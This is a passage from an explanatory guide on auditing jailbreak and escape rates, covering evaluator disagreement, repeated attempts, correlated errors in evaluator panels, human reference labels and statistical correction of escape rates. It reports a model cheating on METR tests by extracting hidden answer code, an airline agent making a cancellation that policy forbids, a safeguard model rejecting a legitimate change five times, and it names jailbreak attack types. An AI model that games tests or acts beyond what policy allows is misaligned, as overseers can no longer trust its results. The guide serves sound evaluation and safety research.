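JADES was the most accurate evaluator on both sets, at 92.3% and 95.2%. It splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. StrongReject came second, at 89.5% and 93.0%. It first checks whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the rest is. JailbreakBench, which asks for a single overall verdict, did noticeably worse. Mu suggests that dividing the judgement into parts helps. Because the evaluators shared a model, this comparison tests that idea more fairly than comparing the original systems would.

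The implied escape rates on the 330 answers are surprisingly close. The counts below are again calculated from the published percentages.

| | Flags | Escape rate | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 73 | 22.1% | – |
| **JADES** | 77 | 23.3% | 16 |
| **StrongReject** | 80 | 24.2% | 23 |
| **JailbreakBench** | 85 | 25.8% | 48 |

JailbreakBench made three times as many mistakes as JADES, but their escape rates differ by only 2.4 points. An auditor who compared only the rates would conclude that the choice of evaluator hardly matters.

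The two studies are not enough to conclude that the choice of model matters more than the choice of instructions, even though Gao's three prompted models ranged from 3% to 36%. The studies used different answers, Gao's models were much smaller, and an evaluator can have a nearly correct rate by luck.

Both sets Mu used are in English, and each came from the same paper as one of the tested evaluators. JADES's developers also built the first set, so its lead there could partly reflect a shared idea of what counts as success. Its lead on the second set, which came from a competitor's paper, is better evidence. Mu gives no escape rates for individual attacks or tested models, so the study can't show whether changing the evaluator would change their ranking.

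### Many attempts at each request

Testers often run an attack on the same request many times and count the request as broken if any attempt succeeds. This gives the evaluator many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, a request with 100 harmless answers has an 87% chance of counting as broken.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, rescored 310,000 answers from their jailbreak tests of four open-weight models, with and without various defences. They used two attacks, one that varied the characters in the request and one that presented it as a code-completion task. The answers came from 31 combinations of model, attack and defence, each with 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests.

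Two evaluators scored every answer. GPT-5-mini was instructed to decide whether the answer completed the harmful task. WildGuard, a trained classifier, labeled whether the answer was harmful, with the prompt as context. They agreed on 87.6% of answers, so the disagreement rate (D) was 12.4%, and their median kappa was 0.41.

The effect of repeated attempts was clearest for Gemma-2-9B behind a defence that paraphrases prompts. Under the character attack, GPT-5-mini flagged 1.9% of individual answers and WildGuard flagged 18.2%, a gap of 16 points. The gap grew to 58 points when measured by the share of requests with at least one flagged answer, which was 41% for GPT-5-mini and 99% for WildGuard.

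Repeated attempts can also hide disagreement between evaluators when results are reported per request. Against Llama-3.1-8B with no defence, the code attack succeeded in 50% of attempts according to GPT-5-mini and 70% according to WildGuard. The share of requests with at least one success was 95% and 99%, respectively. Auditors should therefore publish the rate per attempt next to the rate per request.

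WildGuard gave the higher rate per request in 24 of the 31 combinations and the lower rate in four. Zhang, Liu and colleagues think WildGuard's rate is too high, and they use GPT-5-mini for their main results. They have little human evidence to support that choice. One author labelled 100 answers from an earlier project, and GPT-5-mini's kappa with those labels was 0.68. None of those answers came from the four models in this test or from an attack with repeated attempts.

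Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect without any attack. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B in their original wording. With one answer per request, all three of their evaluators gave an escape rate of 0%. With 100 answers per request, a phrase list gave 100%, a trained classifier 80%, and a prompted Qwen3-30B 50%. One author read the answers and informally estimated the rate at roughly 42%. If that is about right, repeated asking did get harmful answers to many of the requests, but the phrase list counted more than twice as many as there were.

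### When the best attack becomes the worst

The main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how completely a ranking of attacks can change. They tested eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, again with 50 requests. The table shows four of the attacks, with averages and ranks calculated from the paper's figures for each model.

| Attack | Phrase list | Trained classifier | Prompted Qwen3-30B |
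|---|---|---|---|
| **Translation into a less common language** | 96.0% (1st) | 62.7% (1st) | 2.7% (8th) |
| **Repeated refinement of the prompt** | 91.3% (2nd) | 46.0% (2nd) | 20.7% (6th) |
| **Nested fiction** | 66.0% (joint 4th) | 0.0% (8th) | 37.3% (2nd) |
| **Persuasion** | 62.0% (7th) | 6.7% (joint 5th) | 52.7% (1st) |

For translation, the prompted evaluator is much more accurate. The researchers read the final 50 answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those answers contain no refusal phrase, even though they don't help with the request.

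It's harder to say which evaluator is right about the other attacks, because the team had no independent labels for the answers and didn't validate Qwen3-30B as an evaluator. Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which it then ranked first, so its verdicts may be biased towards its own style. Several attacks produced more than one answer per request, and the three evaluation procedures chose among those answers in different ways. Some of the differences in the table may therefore arise because the evaluators judged different answers.

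In *Depth, Not Breadth*, the order of the attacks was much more stable. Across 15 comparisons of the two attacks on the same model with the same defence, replacing GPT-5-mini with WildGuard reversed the order in three and produced a tie in a fourth. In each of the three reversals, WildGuard scored both attacks at 94% or higher, with a difference of at most five requests in 100, so the new order could easily be due to chance. The order held in the comparison that the paper relies on most, which tests the SAGE defence on Llama-3.1-8B. There, the code attack succeeded on 67 requests and the character attack on 3 according to GPT-5-mini, compared with 72 and 12 according to WildGuard.

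Comparisons between papers are even weaker, because each attack's developers may have used their own evaluator. *MT-JailBench* (2026) tested how much this matters for attacks carried out over several turns of conversation. It compared each attack's escape rate under its original evaluator with its rate when three evaluators all had to agree. The stricter test could not raise any attack's rate, but the rate fell most for the two attacks whose original evaluators were the most permissive, so part of their apparent lead over other attacks had come from an easier standard.

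### Rankings of models

The ranking of the tested models has varied less between evaluators than their escape rates have. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna had the highest average escape rate under all three evaluators, followed by Qwen3-8B and then Llama 2. But Vicuna's average was 87% under the phrase list and 28% under the trained classifier.

*Before the Script, Set the Stage* (2026) reports a similar result with six prompted evaluators, which scored the same stored answers from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as an escape. The escape rate ranged from 48.7% with GPT-5.1 as the evaluator to 71.1% with GPT-OSS-120B, but the evaluators largely agreed on which of the six tested models were more vulnerable.

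One likely reason is that an evaluator's errors depend more on the attack than on the tested model. Erez and colleagues found that disagreement between Grok and the verifier varied widely across attack categories but was similar for all three models. If an evaluator overcounts one attack by about the same amount on every model, it distorts the ranking of attacks but leaves the ranking of models mostly intact.

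Evaluators don't always agree on which model is safer. When the code attack was tested against the SAGE defence, GPT-5-mini labelled the attack successful on 22 requests for Qwen2.5-7B and 15 for Gemma-2-9B, while WildGuard labelled it successful on 12 and 25. Gemma looked safer under GPT-5-mini, and Qwen looked safer under WildGuard. With only 100 requests, neither ranking is reliable, but a developer choosing between the two models could have reached opposite conclusions from the same stored answers, depending on the evaluator.

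Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an evaluator can have different error rates on different attacks, just as it can on different models, so two attacks that work equally often can receive different escape rates even when the same evaluator scores both. An auditor who wants to rank attacks needs to know the evaluator's error rates on each one.

### Which comparisons survive

Researchers who have rescored their own results often report that the scores changed but the main comparison held. In *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (2026), two prompted evaluators agreed on 93.1% of 303 answers. The strongest version of the attack had an escape rate of about 100% under one and 88.8% under the other, but plain translations stayed near 0%, so the large gap between the attack and plain translation remained. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), two evaluators differed by about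 2, 8, 18 and 10 points in four test conditions. Replacing the evaluator's verdicts with human labels did not reverse any of the main rankings.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues, who got steady counts when they repeated their GPT-5-mini run, also rescored part of their data with four different evaluators. The escape rates differed because the evaluators disagreed about how to score code that had the structure of an attack but not its harmful content. The team decided that no neutral standard could settle whether such code counts as an escape. It therefore bases its claims on the difference between two versions of each prompt under one evaluator, and warns against comparing its escape rates with those in other papers.

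A wide gap between two attacks helps protect their order against small shifts between evaluators but doesn't guarantee it. Translation scored 34 points above persuasion with the phrase list used by Nguyen and colleagues, but 50 points below it with the prompted evaluator. Many of the reassuring results come from comparing one prompted language model with another, and such models may make the same mistakes. An auditor who wants to test a ranking should include a different kind of evaluator and have people read a sample of answers from each attack whose position changes.

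## Finding out why evaluators disagree and settling the verdict

Evaluators A and B gave different verdicts on 35 of 1,000 transcripts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't establish which evaluator is wrong, because evaluators can differ in their definitions of success as well as in their error rates. A and B may each have applied their own definition correctly to all 35 transcripts.

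The auditor needs to know why evaluators disagree because different causes need different repairs. For example, changing the instructions won't fix a broken parser, and switching to a better model won't settle whether hints count.

### Sorting the disputed transcripts

It makes sense to check for mechanical causes first, since a parsing fault or a shortened transcript can make a sound evaluator seem unreliable. The auditor should also have each evaluator reread the disputed transcripts a few times, to find the disputes that arise only because an evaluator's verdict normally varies between readings of the same transcript.

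| Cause | Evidence for it | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| **Broken parser** | The raw answer and the recorded verdict differ | Fix the parser and reparse every stored answer |
| **Missing context** | The verdict changes when the evaluator receives the full material | Rerun the evaluator on every transcript with the same gap |
| **Different definitions** | The evaluators describe the answer in the same way but classify it differently | Choose one criterion and rescore everything |
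| **Mistakes** | The evaluators describe the answer differently, and the transcript shows who is right | Measure each evaluator's error rates on labelled transcripts |
| **Ambiguity** | Well-informed people using one criterion still disagree | Report the case as unresolved |

The first two repairs have to cover all transcripts, including those where A and B agree. A parser that turns "no escape" into "escape" creates some disputes but also creates false agreement wherever the other evaluator raised a false alarm.

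Missing context can be harder to spot when some of the evaluators are people, because they may know things that nobody wrote down. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, prompted models came closest to human raters when the scoring guide described something visible in the text. Their scores diverged from the human scores, all in the same direction, when a score depended on outside knowledge, such as how an essay compares with those of other language learners. Shared training or a reluctance to give top scores could also explain the gap. An auditor who suspects missing context can add the unwritten convention to the instructions and see whether the verdicts change.

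Differences in evaluators' definitions are easiest to recognise when nobody disputes the facts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam essay in which three examiners and three language models all identified the same missing citation. One examiner marked such answers strictly, the other two put them in a higher band, and the models placed them in the band between. The marking regulations didn't cover the omission, so rereading the essay could not settle the mark.

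If one evaluator is nearly always more lenient, the two may be using different definitions, or they may be applying the same definition with different strictness. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model scored answers against the same explicit checklist. The researchers removed about a quarter of 25,600 answers because the two models disagreed, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher score on 99.61% of those. The models differed in how strictly they applied the checklist. For example, they deducted different amounts from one answer for an incomplete explanation.

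A more direct test is to give both evaluators the same written criterion and run them again. The result can mislead in two ways. First, an evaluator may largely ignore the new wording. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, cites an experiment by Alloula and colleagues that gave evaluators altered safety definitions. Following these definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but only about 5% changed. Second, the evaluators may agree more with each other without getting any closer to people's verdicts, as happened after the rewrite in *Agreement Without Alignment*.

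When A reports that the chatbot named the gardener and B reports that it refused, someone can settle it by reading the transcript. To find out what misled the evaluator, the auditor can change one feature that the criterion treats as irrelevant. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did this in *Safer or Luckier?*. They showed 11 models two copies of the same answer, one with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. The correct response was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for the copy with the apology was 97%, where 100% would mean choosing it every time.

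Suppose the 1,000 transcripts come from the publisher's chatbot, and the auditor sorts the 35 disputes like this:

| Cause | Flagged only by A | Flagged only by B | Escapes under the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parser recorded A's "no escape" as "escape"** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **A received only the start of the story** | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| **A counts hints and B doesn't** | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **One evaluator misread the answer** | 3 | 6 | 5 |
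| **Reviewers can't agree** | 1 | 2 | Unresolved |

Only nine of the 35 disputes are mistakes in the ordinary sense. If A and B are right wherever they agree, the escape rate is between 2.2% and 2.5%, depending on the three unresolved cases, in which the chatbot names the gardener and then claims to have made it up. If the publisher had decided that hints count, the rate would be between 3.3% and 3.6%, so the definition affects the rate more than the unresolved cases do.

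### The tau2-bench study

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how much evaluators can disagree when they measure different properties. The study uses tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent answers customer requests for an airline or a shop and can change the company's database. Im ran 90 tasks with two models under four set-ups, three times each, for 2,160 episodes.

Three kinds of evaluator scored every episode. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database with the correct one. A prompted model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls and returns pass or fail. A simple rule compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

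In one episode, a customer asks to cancel a reservation, which the airline's policy doesn't allow, and the agent cancels it anyway. The benchmark fails the episode because the database is wrong. The prompted model passes it after reading a polite and apparently successful conversation. The rule labels the cancellation a forbidden change.

Across all the episodes, the prompted model repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. The model passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, but failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

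Im's further tests rule out some possible causes. Im counted an episode as a pass when its two readings disagreed, which happened occasionally, but handling these cases differently changed no agreement figure by more than 1.8 percentage points. The software had also shortened long conversations before the prompted model read them. When Im supplied the full text for 120 episodes, 57 of which had exceeded the length limit, only eight verdicts changed. Adding the company's policy to the instructions also made little difference.

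Two people then labelled those 120 episodes. They found 11 forbidden changes to the database and judged 55 episodes correct in every respect. The table shows how the evaluators did on both groups when the prompted models were given full conversations.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 10 | 1 |
| **GPT-4.1 mini with the policy** | 11 | 0 |
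| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 6 | 11 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy** | 0 | 40 |
| **Database-change rule** | 0 | 2 |
| **Benchmark's scoring** | 0 | 9 |

A stronger model caught more of the forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught all of them, but only by failing almost every episode, including most of the correct ones.

The rule could not have missed a forbidden change, so its perfect score is weak evidence of its accuracy. Im counted an episode as a forbidden change only if the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for, which is exactly what the rule detects. A fairer test is the wider group of 53 episodes in which people judged the agent's decision about changing the data to be wrong. The rule caught 24 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the benchmark caught 40. In most of the episodes the rule missed, a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or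 made it at the wrong time. The rule also needs someone to specify in advance which tasks call for a change.

Missing context did cause errors elsewhere in the same study. Some set-ups included a safeguard, another prompted model that checked each proposed change before the agent could make it. In one episode the safeguard rejected a legitimate order change five times, repeatedly objecting that nothing confirmed the order's status. The status was at character 950 of the record, but the software had passed the safeguard only the first 800 characters. An auditor who saw only the rejections might have blamed the model or its instructions.

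### A scoring rule that decides the result

Even when people agree about what happened in every transcript, the result can depend on how they count it. This happened in June, when METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs.

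GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Count as failures (METR's standard rule)** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
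| **Discard** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count as successes** | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also notes that the result depends on how well it detected cheating, so a better evaluator could change the first two figures.

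An escape audit needs a similar rule for attempts that succeed in an unintended way, such as when an agent reads the target file because someone left it in the wrong folder. The auditor should write the rule before seeing the results and, if the choice of rule matters, publish the rate under each reasonable alternative.

### Building reference labels

To tell whether evaluators disagree because of mistakes, different definitions or ambiguity, the auditor needs labels that don't depend on any of the evaluators. The first step is to write a criterion with rules for awkward cases. If the criterion covers several questions, reviewers should answer each one separately. Im's reviewers decided whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the data or leave it alone. A single pass or fail would hide cases where the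 agent got one of these right and another wrong.

Next, the auditor chooses the transcripts. Disputed ones deserve extra attention, but the sample also needs undisputed ones to catch mistakes the evaluators share. Im sampled episodes by task type, set-up and pattern of disagreement, and recorded how many episodes each one represented so that the results could be weighted back to all 2,160.

At least two people should then label the sample independently, without seeing any evaluator's verdict. A reviewer who has read "no escape" may search less carefully for an escape. Im's reviewers received the policy, the whole conversation, the agent's changes to the database and the results of those changes. They didn't see which model or set-up had produced the episode, how any evaluator had scored it, or the benchmark's correct answer. Im found that the software had cut off some tool results in this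 material, much as it had for the safeguard, so Im regenerated everything before labelling began.

The auditor should calculate the reviewers' agreement before they discuss their answers, because discussion will raise it. The kappa between Im's reviewers was 0.69 on handling the request, 0.48 on changing the data and 0.32 on complying with the policy. They met once about the compliance question, agreed to judge compliance by the state of things at the end of the conversation, and then answered the question again independently. Raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa fell to 0.31 because both reviewers answered "compliant" more often, which raised chance agreement from about 49% to 63% (calculated from the published figures).

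The last step is adjudication, in which the reviewers settle the remaining disputes. Im and a colleague met to settle 80 labels across 62 episodes, wrote down a reason for each and kept the original labels. Im then repeated the comparison using only the labels on which the two had agreed independently. The main conclusions held, so they didn't depend on the decisions made in the meeting. Both reviewers worked for the same company, however, and an outside reviewer would have made the evidence stronger.

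In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person labelled the sample of 105 responses, and the researchers left those labels unchanged when they compared them with the evaluator's. This guards against adjusting the labels to match, but with only one labeller, they couldn't measure agreement between people. They also report how well the evaluator's labels agreed across three versions of its instructions, but warn that this doesn't measure agreement with people.

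With reference labels in place, the auditor can count each evaluator's mistakes and later use the error rates to correct the escape rate.

### When people still disagree

Reviewers who have the full transcript and a clear criterion may still disagree. If they disagree even after discussing the criterion, their disagreement is a finding about the test, and an auditor who reports only the majority vote hides it.

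People may agree with each other no better than they agree with the evaluator. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) used a prompted model to judge whether another model had held its position or given in. The evaluator's kappa with human labels was between 0.41 and 0.47, and the kappa between two people on the same items was only 0.40. Most disagreements were over answers in which the model partly gave in. The comparison covers only 30 items, but it suggests that replacing the evaluator would not have helped much.

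Requiring one correct answer for every case can also lead an auditor to choose the wrong evaluator. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) compared the usual practice, which combines several human ratings into one label per item, with methods that allow for principled disagreement. The usual practice sometimes selected an evaluator that performed up to 34% worse than the one the other methods selected.

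Reynolds treats disagreement as a sign of a possible fault in the test item or the labelling procedure, and lets items stay unresolved. Only one of the six related benchmarks Reynolds compares allows unresolved items. In an escape audit, the simplest approach is to publish the number of unresolved transcripts and give the escape rate as a range, like the 2.2% to 2.5% for the publisher's chatbot. If the unresolved cases have something in common, the auditor can add a rule for them to the next version of the criterion.

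Some questions may need more than a new rule. Even after their meeting, Im's reviewers disagreed about policy compliance in roughly a quarter of episodes. On that question, none of the evaluators in the main comparison beat a script that always answered "compliant", and Im declines to rank them on it. Im suggests breaking the policy into clauses that software or a reviewer can check against particular events.

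### Panels and correlated errors

A majority vote among evaluators seems a cheaper way to settle disputes, but its accuracy depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If three evaluators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single evaluator.

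Yang and colleagues tested panels of repeated answers from one model. They measured how strongly the votes' errors were correlated, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. With Qwen3-1.7B, a single vote was right 46.3% of the time, a panel of three 47.5% and a panel of five 48.2%.

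That example needs care because more votes help only if each is right more than half the time. With each vote right 46.3% of the time, five independent votes would have lowered accuracy to about 43%. The results across the LLMBar panels are more persuasive. Predictions that assumed independent votes had a median error of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for predictions that allowed for the correlation. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent votes would have done.

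Kohli and Hossain's team both express the problem as an effective number of votes:

Effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of evaluators and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. On two of the three datasets, the best single model clearly beat the panel, and on the third they were level. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. (The three-model majority on the Garak responses also did slightly worse than its best member.)

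Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were less independent than weaker models, even though competing companies make them. On a general set of paired answers, the three were more accurate than the small open-weight models in the study, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of paired answers about safety, the correlation was 0.60, which makes the three evaluators equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote on that set was right 68% of the time, below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

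The cause of the correlation is uncertain. Models may share training data, training methods and blind spots, and strong models may fail mainly on the same hard cases. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation on the general set and reduced it only slightly on the safety set, but the adjustment used the weaker models' results to decide which cases were hard.

Suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of escapes. If their errors are independent, both miss the same escape 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both miss it 13.6% of the time (0.2² + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8). In the correlated case, an auditor who treats two "no escape" verdicts as independent will underestimate the share of escapes that both miss by a factor of more than three.

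Panels can still help if their members have different weaknesses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three panels on 2,303 pairs of answers, each labelled for safety by three people. The single models agreed with the human majority 62% to 71% of the time, and the panels roughly matched or beat the best of them. The most robust panel was Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which the researchers chose partly because Claude and Llama had opposite biases about answer order.

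Even this panel remained sensitive to apologies and to the order of the answers. Claude and Llama both strongly favoured apologetic answers in the test with identical copies. Two of the three votes therefore leaned the same way, which probably explains why the vote didn't remove that bias. The researchers also chose the panel's members using results from the same tests they then used to judge the panel, so it might do less well on new material. All the models in *Safer or Luckier?* date from 2024 or earlier.

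Adding weaker models can help for the same reason. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six stronger ones, the majority's accuracy on the safety set rose from 67.3% to 71.3%. On the general set, however, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the GPT, Claude and Grok panel (93.3%). An auditor therefore can't tell from the effective number of votes which panel will be most accurate. She has to test the candidates on labelled transcripts and look at which escapes they miss together.

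An evaluator that reads different evidence may add more than another language model would. In the airline episode, a second model reading the same polite conversation could easily have made the same mistake as the first, but the database log showed the cancellation. If the evaluators still disagree, that is a good reason to have people read the transcript. People should also read a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because those can be wrong too. On one of Kohli's datasets, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

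## Correcting an escape rate for evaluator error

An auditor can use reference labels to measure how often her evaluator misses escapes and how often it raises false alarms. With those two rates, she can estimate what the escape rate would have been without the evaluator's mistakes. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as evaluators.

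### From the reported rate back to the true rate

The correction starts from the relation between the true escape rate and the rate that an evaluator reports on average:

Reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

Reported rate = false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true rate

The auditor has a figure for everything here except the true rate, so she can solve for it:

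Corrected rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The Rogan-Gladen estimator corrects an escape rate using the evaluator's sensitivity and false positive rate. Suppose an evaluator flags 300 of 2,000 transcripts, or 15%. On a separate labelled set, it flagged 90 of 100 true escapes and 10 of 200 non-escapes, so its sensitivity is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%. The corrected escape rate is (15 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 11.8%.

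With these error rates, the reported escape rate is too high when the true rate is below 33%, because false alarms then outnumber misses, and too low when the true rate is above 33%. Well-defended models usually have true rates below 33%, so their reported rates tend to be too high.

The same relation can convert a release limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate that the evaluator reports, as in *Noisy but Valid* (2026). If the publisher wants a true escape rate below 5%, the matching limit for this evaluator is 5% + 85% × 5%, or 9.25%. If an auditor compared the raw rate with 5% instead, a chatbot that never gave the ending away would fail about half the time, because false alarms alone produce a rate of around 5%.

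The corrected rate is negative when the reported rate is lower than the false positive rate. A slightly negative result is normal if escapes are rare, and auditors round it up to zero. A very negative result means that the error rates don't fit the audit. For example, the correction would turn the MLCommons benchmark's reported rate of 11.08% on plain requests into −59%. Maple and colleagues advise readers not to treat the benchmark's absolute rates as precise. Its grades compare each model with a fixed reference under the same evaluator, which should cancel some of the error, but not all of it if the evaluator errs more on some models or attacks.

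### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate depends on three measured percentages, and each has its own sampling error. Let R be the reported rate among n transcripts, S the sensitivity measured on m₁ true escapes, F the false positive rate measured on m₀ non-escapes, and T the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give the variance of T as approximately

[R(1 − R)/n + (1 − T)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ + T² × S(1 − S)/m₁] / (S − F)²

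A simple 95% interval is T plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. In the example, that is 11.8% ± 3.7 points, or 8.0% to 15.5%. An auditor who treated the 90% and the 5% as exact would report ±1.8 points, about half the proper width.

Uncertainty about the false positive rate contributes 71% of the variance, sampling error from the 2,000 transcripts 24%, and uncertainty about the sensitivity 5%. Scoring more transcripts would therefore narrow the interval only slightly. Even with an unlimited number of transcripts, it would be ±3.2 points.

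Labelling the right transcripts helps more. A rule that Lee and colleagues derive suggests labelling about four non-escapes for every escape in this case. With 300 labels, that gives ±3.6 points, compared with ±4.1 for an equal split. The auditor can only approximate this ratio, since she doesn't know which transcripts are escapes until someone has read them.

For small samples, Lee and colleagues adjust the counts slightly before calculating the interval, which here gives 7.5% to 15.3%. In their simulations with 1,000 scored items and 200 labels, the adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while an ordinary interval around the uncorrected rate almost always missed it. On real votes between chatbot answers, their intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, and an auditor who leaves out the correction has the same uncertainty but doesn't report it.

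The denominator, S − F, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that flags escapes and non-escapes equally often. The correction only makes sense if the evaluator does better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. The correction also works badly if J is small. With a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 30%, J is 0.2, so any error in the reported rate becomes five times larger in the corrected rate.

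The human labels may also be wrong. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) publishes its evaluator's error rates with 95% intervals for each subject area. It had reviewers relabel the 84 answers on which the evaluator and the original human label disagreed, without showing them either verdict. The reviewers agreed with the evaluator on 18, which reduced its apparent mistakes from 84 to 66. Rechecking only the disagreements can lower this count but not raise it, because it misses answers that both the evaluator and the first labeller got wrong.

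### When it is better to ignore the evaluator

The auditor in the example could have read 300 randomly chosen transcripts and ignored the evaluator. Her interval would have been about ±3.6 points, as narrow as the one she got by combining 2,000 evaluator verdicts with 300 labels.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected rate has a smaller variance than a rate estimated from the same number of human labels alone. By their formula, for an evaluator with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, the true rate must be between about 6% and 94%, even if the evaluator scores an unlimited number of transcripts. With 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, the lower limit is about 1%. None of the seven evaluators they tested on the chatbot votes met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

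An auditor can also label a random sample of the audit's own transcripts, calculate the evaluator's rate minus the human rate in that sample, and subtract the difference from the evaluator's rate for the whole audit. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. A refined version, PPI++, gives the evaluator less weight when its verdicts carry little information, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared it with the Rogan-Gladen estimator and found that it gives a more precise estimate from the same data.

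This method needs a labelled sample with the same mix of escapes and non-escapes as the audit. The 300 labels in the example don't qualify because a third of them are escapes. The evaluator raised 100 flags on those 300 transcripts (90 correct and 10 wrong), which equals the number of true escapes, so the difference is zero and the method would leave the reported 15% unchanged. The Rogan-Gladen estimator needs only the two error rates to be the same in the labelled sample and the audit, and it gives 11.8%.

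### Multiplying by precision

Gao recommends the simpler correction of multiplying the reported rate by the evaluator's precision. If 70.6% of the flags in the example are right, the result is 15% × 0.706, or 10.6%.

Multiplying the reported rate by precision removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the escapes that the evaluator missed. The result is the share of transcripts correctly flagged as escapes, which equals the true rate times sensitivity. Sensitivity here is 0.9, so the result is only 10% below the true rate.

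A precision correction doesn't fix low sensitivity, as Gao acknowledges. In Gao's test, it would lower the HarmBench classifier's rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. But it would leave the rate from Qwen2.5-7B, which missed most of the escapes, at about 8%. Dividing the corrected rate by the sensitivity fixes this, but the auditor can't measure sensitivity by reading only flagged transcripts.

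Because precision falls as escapes get rarer, the auditor also has to measure it on flags from the audit she is correcting.

### When escapes are rare

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts to leave a sandbox and succeeds 10 times. The evaluator has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, which would be good by the standards of published evaluators.

| | Runs | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|
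| **True escapes** | 10 | 9.5 |
| **Non-escapes** | 9,990 | 199.8 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 209.3 |

The auditor reports an escape rate of 2.1%, about 21 times the true rate of 0.1%. Fewer than 5% of the flagged runs are escapes.

If she knew both error rates exactly, the Rogan-Gladen estimator would on average return 0.1%. But chance alone makes the number of flags vary by about 28 in either direction, which moves the corrected rate by 0.3 percentage points, three times the rate she is trying to measure.

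In practice she also has to estimate the false positive rate. If she found 20 false alarms among 1,000 labelled non-escapes, the 95% interval for that rate is 1.3% to 3.1%. The corrected escape rate is about 0.8% at the low end of that interval and below zero at the high end.

Finding no false alarms in a few hundred non-escapes doesn't show that the false positive rate is negligible. If the true rate were 1.5%, a sample of 200 would contain no false alarms about 5% of the time, so a clean sample of that size can't rule out a rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, 10,000 harmless runs would produce about 150 false flags. The upper limit for a clean sample is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

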